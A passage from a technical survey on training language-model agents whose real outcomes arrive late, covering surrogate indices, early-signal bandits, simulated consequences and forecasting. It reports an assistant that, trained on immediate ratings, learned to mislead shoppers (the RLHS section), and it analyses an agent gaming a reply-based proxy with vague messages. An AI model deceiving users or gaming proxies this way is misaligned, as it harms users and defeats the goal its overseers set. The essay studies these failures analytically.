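Published systems that learn from real outcomes have delays much shorter than six months. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to forecast events days to several weeks ahead, using only news from before each forecast date. The table compares their work with the systems already described.

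| System | Task | Delay | How it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureWorld | Forecasting events | 1 day | Daily GRPO updates |
| SPAR | Selling to merchants | Up to 7 days after the last contact | Revises its list of strategies, not the model |
| SalesLoop | Ranking car buyers | Up to 30 days | Monthly updates |
| TWICE | Predicting purchases after ad clicks | Up to 30 days | Hourly updates |
| Future-as-Label | Forecasting events | Days to several weeks | GRPO on events that have already happened |

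SalesLoop comes closest to the sales agent's situation. About 1.5% of potential buyers convert, and the model learns from them once a month. In a 160-day live test with 280 salespeople, it raised conversions by 4.7% in one province and 8.7% in another. The 4.7% gain is barely statistically significant, but the advantage grew over time, as expected if the model was learning from its results. SalesLoop doesn't correct for changes in its policy. Zhang argues that the correction is unnecessary for a model that scores customers instead of sampling actions, and relies on small updates to keep each version close to the last.

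None of these systems relabels goals or calculates hindsight ratios. SPAR comes closest, because its language model evaluates a strategy after the outcome is known, but that outcome takes days, not months. I found no test of a hindsight method on real outcomes that take months.

The two forecasting systems also have an advantage over a sales agent because a forecast doesn't change the event. Once the outcome is known, the trainer can score any forecast, even one the model never made. Turtel and colleagues therefore had the current model make four new forecasts for each past event, which avoids the problem of an outdated policy. Training on 5,120 past events reduced the model's average squared error by 27% on forecasting questions written by people. By contrast, when a customer turns down a standard proposal, nobody finds out how that customer would have answered a tailored one.

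FutureWorld's agents also improved over eight days of training, but the system discarded an average of 35.65% of its questions because no answer was available when it checked. Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work.

A simulation can make delayed consequences repeatable. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had language models buy stock for a simulated food wholesaler over 90 days. In some versions, customers who received incomplete deliveries reduced their orders over the following weeks. Only 3 of 16 models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule.

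The models often failed to connect the lost orders to their own decisions, and seldom acted in time when they did. In a closer study of nine models, customers reacted this way in 323 runs. The models wrote down the connection in 69 of these runs, but in only 12 of those did they also protect all their customers from further shortages within three days. On day 33, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed falling orders on outside demand, and it acted on day 71.

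Bansal and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, by having it continue from saved mornings in earlier runs. On a business it had not seen before, it stopped protecting customers an average of once per run, down from 5.8 times, and the share of runs that lost more than $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the increase could be chance. The more consistent protection also cost money, because the model still ordered too little stock early on and had to buy emergency supplies to keep its commitments.

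## What can stand in for an outcome that has not arrived?

Instead of waiting six months for a contract, the sales agent could train on an early sign (such as a customer's reply), a simulation of what the customer will do, or the results of similar past events. Each substitute depends on an assumption about the missing outcome, and the agent learns the wrong lesson if that assumption is false.

### Replies in place of contracts

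Suppose customers reply within two weeks to 10% of standard proposals (A) and 30% of tailored ones (B), and a tenth of the replies lead to contracts. The success rates are still 1% and 3%, but the earlier sample-size formula, applied to replies, gives

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.7)}{(0.3 - 0.1)^2} \approx 59.$$

About 60 proposals of each type are therefore enough, instead of 765. At ten proposals a day, the agent gets its answer in under four weeks instead of 11 months.

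To compare actions by their replies, the agent has to know what a reply is worth. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, first released as a working paper in 2019, estimate this from older records. The surrogate index is the predicted long-term outcome $Y$, given the early signals $S$ and what was known beforehand, $X$:

$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s, X=x].$$

For the sales agent, the index is 0.1 after a reply and 0 without one. It averages 0.03 for tailored proposals and 0.01 for standard ones, which are the true success rates. When there are several signals, such as replies, meetings and price requests, a regression on past customers sets the weight of each. Those customers' records don't have to show which proposal they received.

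The method needs three conditions. The choice of action must be random or, once $X$ is known, unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. The signals must predict the outcome in the same way now as in the old records. And the action must affect the outcome only through the signals, a condition called surrogacy. For example, if the agent knows that a customer replied, also knowing which proposal the customer received must not improve its prediction of whether the customer will sign a contract. Surrogacy can't be tested at this stage, because the new records have no outcomes and the old ones have no actions.

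Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training experiment in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and learned the index from three others. With six quarters of data, their estimates came close to the program's measured effects over nine years. For average employment, the standard errors were 35% smaller than with the real long-term outcome, because the index leaves out later ups and downs unrelated to the program.

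Early data can be useful even when directly optimizing an early measure is not. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), the index gave estimates after the first month that were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. But a targeting policy that maximized revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy.

Companies use the index mainly to run more experiments. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) checked it on 200 tests at Netflix and concluded that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the gain from running more short tests outweighs the loss of reliability. Some companies use a cruder version that *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls an autosurrogate. They take the short-run effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, as their estimate of the long-run effect.

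### Replies that lead nowhere

An agent that writes its own messages can find ways to get more replies without getting more contracts. Suppose it discovers a third type of proposal (C), a vague note that looks like a query about an existing order. Most customers who reply just want to know what the note is about.

| Proposal | Replies | Contracts per reply | Success rate predicted by the index | True success rate |
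|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (A) | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Tailored (B) | 30% | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Vague (C) | 60% | 0.5% | 6% | 0.3% |

The index rates C twice as high as B, although C wins only a tenth as many contracts per proposal. Collecting more replies only makes the agent more confident in this wrong ranking. If it sends only C, at ten proposals a day, it will have sent 1,800 before the first complete results arrive. Those will win about 5 contracts, while the same number of tailored proposals would have won 54.

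Surrogacy can also fail without a trick like this. Suppose 20% of replies to standard proposals lead to contracts, but only 6.7% of replies to tailored ones do, because tailoring mostly attracts people who are only curious. Both types of proposal then win contracts 2% of the time. With equal numbers of each, 10% of all replies still lead to contracts, so the index rates B three times as high as A.

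Hidden causes are another problem, described in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024). In the old records, keen customers were more likely both to reply and to sign, so the link between replies and contracts overstates how much a reply helps cause a contract. An action that gets lukewarm customers to reply then receives too much credit. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, an action raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) also develops a version of the index for cases with hidden causes, but any such correction needs further assumptions.

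### Beliefs that change with each new signal

The agent can also treat early signals as provisional evidence of the outcome. *Impatient Bandits* introduced a way to do this in 2023 for recommending new podcasts on Spotify. The reward is the number of days on which a user returns to a show in the 59 days after first hearing it. If the system waited for that number, it would have no reward data on any new show for two months.

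The method learns from older shows how listening usually develops. It represents a show's average day-by-day pattern as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the variation between individual listeners by a second covariance $V$. Once it has observed the first $\ell$ days of one user's listening, $z_{1:\ell}$, it updates the expected pattern for all 59 days:

$$\mu' = \mu + \Sigma_{\cdot,1:\ell}\,\big(\Sigma_{1:\ell,1:\ell} + V_{1:\ell,1:\ell}\big)^{-1}(z_{1:\ell} - \mu_{1:\ell}).$$

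If a user returns more often than expected in the first week, the estimates for later weeks rise. They rise more if early and late listening were strongly correlated in older shows, and less if listeners vary a lot. To choose a show, the method samples one value for each show from its current probability distribution and recommends the show with the highest value, so shows with uncertain estimates still have a chance of being recommended.

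In Spotify's data, the first eight days explained half of the variance in how well shows retained listeners, and the first month explained 95%. In a simulation of 180 days of recommendations from 200 shows, an agent that optimized only for whether users returned on the second day did well for about a month, then stopped improving because it had settled on the wrong shows. An agent that waited for full results did poorly for the first 60 days. The method that updated its estimates daily performed nearly as well as an imaginary agent that saw all 59 days at once.

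The 2025 version of *Impatient Bandits* reports a two-month live test with hundreds of millions of users. For recently released shows, its recommendations led to over 50% more listening days per display in the following 60 days than those of a system that waited for full results. Across all shows, the gain was 7%, with slightly fewer first listens. The live system did not deliberately explore, so the test supports the method of updating beliefs but not the full algorithm.

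The method relies heavily on what it learned from older shows. In a simulation without that knowledge, it did about as badly as waiting for the final reward. Podcasts also suit the method because each early day of listening counts toward the final reward, whereas a reply is not part of a contract. Even with this method, the sales agent would overestimate C at first if it had learned only from proposals A and B, but it would treat that estimate as uncertain and revise it when contracts failed to appear.

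### Simulated consequences

A simulator can supply an outcome without any wait. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) uses one to correct a fault in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, so they must guess how well it will turn out, and the answer itself can influence that guess. A shopping assistant may get a high rating for falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution, because the buyer finds out only later.

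Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) moves the rating to after the consequences:

1. The assistant talks to a simulated shopper who has a requirement, such as 8K resolution. The assistant can see the features of three products, but the shopper has to ask about them.
2. The shopper buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A language model acting as a world model simulates what the shopper then finds out, for example that the television lacks 8K.
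4. A simulated judge compares two such interactions and picks the better one. Standard methods (PPO or DPO) train the assistant on these preferences.

Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each kind of task, with Llama-3.1-70B as both judge and world model. They scored the shopper's true utility as −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The table gives results for a Llama-2-7B assistant trained with PPO, with ratings also scaled from −1 to 1.

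| When the judge rates the assistant | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate ratings, the assistant learned to please shoppers and mislead them. In a study, 200 people then used assistants trained with RLHF and RLHS. At first, they rated the two about equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for RLHF and 3.69 for RLHS. After they learned whether their product met the requirement, the average ratings were 2.65 for RLHF and 3.71 for RLHS. The share who regretted their decision was 64% with RLHF and 23% with RLHS. The gap is large, although the purchases were not real and the participants' requirements were assigned to them.

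Even the small model's simulations worked because the world model can predict the outcome without reading the conversation. Its mistakes are then unrelated to what the assistant claims, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. The simulated outcomes can still be wrong. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping a simulation early shrinks exponentially as the simulation gets longer, but the proof doesn't cover the simulator's accuracy.

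Whether a television has 8K doesn't depend on what the assistant says, but the sales agent's proposal is supposed to change what the customer does, so a simulator has to predict the result from the proposal's text. The agent could then learn to persuade the simulated customer with arguments that don't work on real ones. And if the simulator wrongly gives standard proposals the higher success rate, the agent will learn to prefer them, even if it trains on a million simulated customers. To check the simulator's success rates of 1% and 3%, someone would still have to send about 1,530 real proposals and wait for the outcomes.

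### Questions that the world has already answered

Forecasting offers real outcomes without the wait, because the trainer can ask about past events while hiding what came later. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and later on 100,000 generated ones as well. The model saw news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability $p$. Its reward was the negative Brier score, $-(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. If the true probability is $q$, the average penalty is

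$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when the model reports $q$ itself.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation undoes this. Suppose an event happens one time in ten and the model's forecasts are all close to 10%. When the event happens, raising the forecast by a point improves the score nine times as much as lowering it by a point when the event doesn't happen. This balances the event's rarity, so the forecasts stay near 10%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two improvements equally large, so the nine downward pushes outweigh the one upward push and the forecasts drift toward zero. Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with the division, and 7.9% without it.

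On 1,265 later questions, their best model's combined forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market price. In the 2026 follow-up, Turtel and colleagues tested whether repeated sampling could explain such gains. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model lowered its score on Metaculus questions by only 3%, while training lowered it by 27%.

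Newer systems also train the agent to find its own evidence. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the agent search the news and forecast each event on several dates before it resolves, so 1,028 events provide 3,965 training tasks. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. Training on several dates worked better than training on one, though forecasts of the same event share one outcome and so provide less information than forecasts of as many separate events. In one version, the agent carries notes from one date to the next but gets no credit when a note improves a later forecast. Ye and colleagues leave that credit assignment problem to future work.

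*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian et al., 2026) reports that a small trained model beat Claude Opus 4.5 and three other large models, scoring 0.254 against 0.256 for Opus (lower is better). This is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because always answering 50% scores 0.25, so none of the models beat a constant guess on these questions, which the researchers had chosen because the market was undecided. The improvement in calibration is more convincing, as the average gap between the trained model's stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 0.185 to 0.128.

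Even an outcome that arrives promptly is a noisy signal of an event's probability. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) therefore used the market prices of unresolved events as a stand-in for their true probabilities, and training on these prices worked better than training on resolved events. A price is less noisy than a 0 or a 1, but a model trained on it learns to match the market's forecasts, including its mistakes.

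### When later knowledge leaks in

Training a model to forecast past events works only if it doesn't already know the outcomes. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) defines leakage by two dates, the supposed date of the forecast and the later date when the model's training data end. If the model learned the outcome from data between those dates, it can recall the answer instead of predicting it. For events with a 30% chance, a model that always forecasts 30% gets an average Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A model that recalls the outcome half the time and forecasts 30% otherwise averages 0.105, so it seems twice as good. Training on such events also rewards the model for relying on memories that it won't have for new events.

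A model's pretraining data may include questions that have already resolved, as the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out, so trainers use events from after those data end. Outcomes can also leak through web pages with wrong dates or through the choice of questions. If a data set contains only resolved questions, "Will this happen before 2030?" can appear in it before 2030 only if the answer is yes. Repeating questions is also a leak. Because the model "learns the future" on a second pass, Turtel and colleagues show it each question only once, in date order.

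Filters can also leave an agent with outdated material. Afifi and colleagues block prediction markets, remove pages dated after the forecast and have another model reject anything suspicious. In one example, their trained agent had to forecast in June 2026 whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter rejected two pages, which left the agent with material from 2024. It considered what Trump might do if elected and gave a probability of 20%. No meeting took place, so this forecast would have earned a reward of 0.96 out of 1 in training, despite the poor research behind it.

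Han and colleagues avoid leakage altogether by asking only about events that haven't happened yet, but then the agent has to wait for the outcome.

### Why forecasts are easier to train on than proposals

As the previous section explained, a trainer can score any forecast of a past event, but taking an action reveals only that action's result. Forecasts also allow fairer comparisons within a GRPO group. All the forecasts in a group concern the same event, so chance in how it turned out affects all their scores, and subtracting the group's average removes much of that effect. If the group is instead eight proposals sent to eight customers, chance affects each one differently, and subtracting the average leaves most of the effect in place.

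This advantage disappears if people act on the forecast. Suppose a model wrongly gives a promising customer a 0.5% chance of signing, so the salespeople don't call. The customer doesn't sign, the forecast gets an almost perfect score, and training reinforces the mistake.

The sales agent can still use forecasting for part of its problem. A model can be trained on old deals to predict whether a customer who has replied will go on to sign. During training, the model should see each customer file only as it was when the reply arrived, because notes from later meetings would leak the result. The agent can then use the model's forecast as a surrogate index that takes account of the reply's content.

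### Credit for the reply now and the contract later

Hindsight credit assignment can use the same index. Athey and colleagues define a surrogate score, the probability that someone received the treatment given the early signals. Dividing this score by the prior probability of treatment gives a hindsight ratio that uses the signals in place of the outcome. With equal numbers of A and B, 75% of replies follow a tailored proposal, so the ratio for B given a reply is $0.75/0.5 = 1.5$, the same as its ratio given a contract.

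The two ratios match because of surrogacy. If the proposal matters only through the reply, a contract adds no further evidence about which proposal the agent sent. The agent can therefore estimate the ratio from 200 replies per 1,000 proposals instead of 20 contracts, which cuts the standard error of B's share from about 10 percentage points to 3. After two weeks, its estimate for an action $a$ is the average of the hindsight ratio times the index:

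$$\hat Q_{\text{early}}(a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{h(a|S)}{\pi(a)}\,\mu(S)\Big].$$

Replies arrive for 20% of proposals, so the estimate for B is $0.2 \times 1.5 \times 0.1 = 0.03$.

Six months later, the agent knows whether each customer signed, and can add a correction for the proposal it actually sent:

$$\hat Q(a) = \hat Q_{\text{early}}(a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\mathbf{1}[A=a]}{\pi(a)}\,\big(Y - \mu(S)\big)\Big].$$

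The indicator $\mathbf{1}[A=a]$ is 1 if the agent sent type $a$ and 0 otherwise. For types A and B, the correction averages zero because a tenth of replies become contracts. For the vague proposal C, almost no replies become contracts, so the correction removes the credit that C received too early.

It may seem simpler to replace the predicted contracts with the real ones and keep the ratios learned from replies. The table shows what happens if the agent sends all three types equally often:

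| Estimated success rate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After two weeks, from replies | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| After six months, real contracts with the reply ratios | 0.4% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| After six months, with the correction | 1% | 3% | 0.3% |

The shortcut still ranks C first. Most replies follow a vague proposal, so C gets most of the credit for contracts that A and B won. The agent has to use the correction or recalculate the ratios with contracts as the outcome.

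The correction is as noisy as the contracts, so it can't speed up a close comparison. But it can expose a badly misleading signal with few proposals. If the agent sends 100 vague proposals and gets 60 replies, the index predicts six contracts. If the index were right, the chance of getting none would be about 0.2%. An agent that limits each new type to 100 proposals until their results arrive would lose about 3 contracts to this mistake, instead of 49. There seems to be no published test of this combination of early and final hindsight credit.
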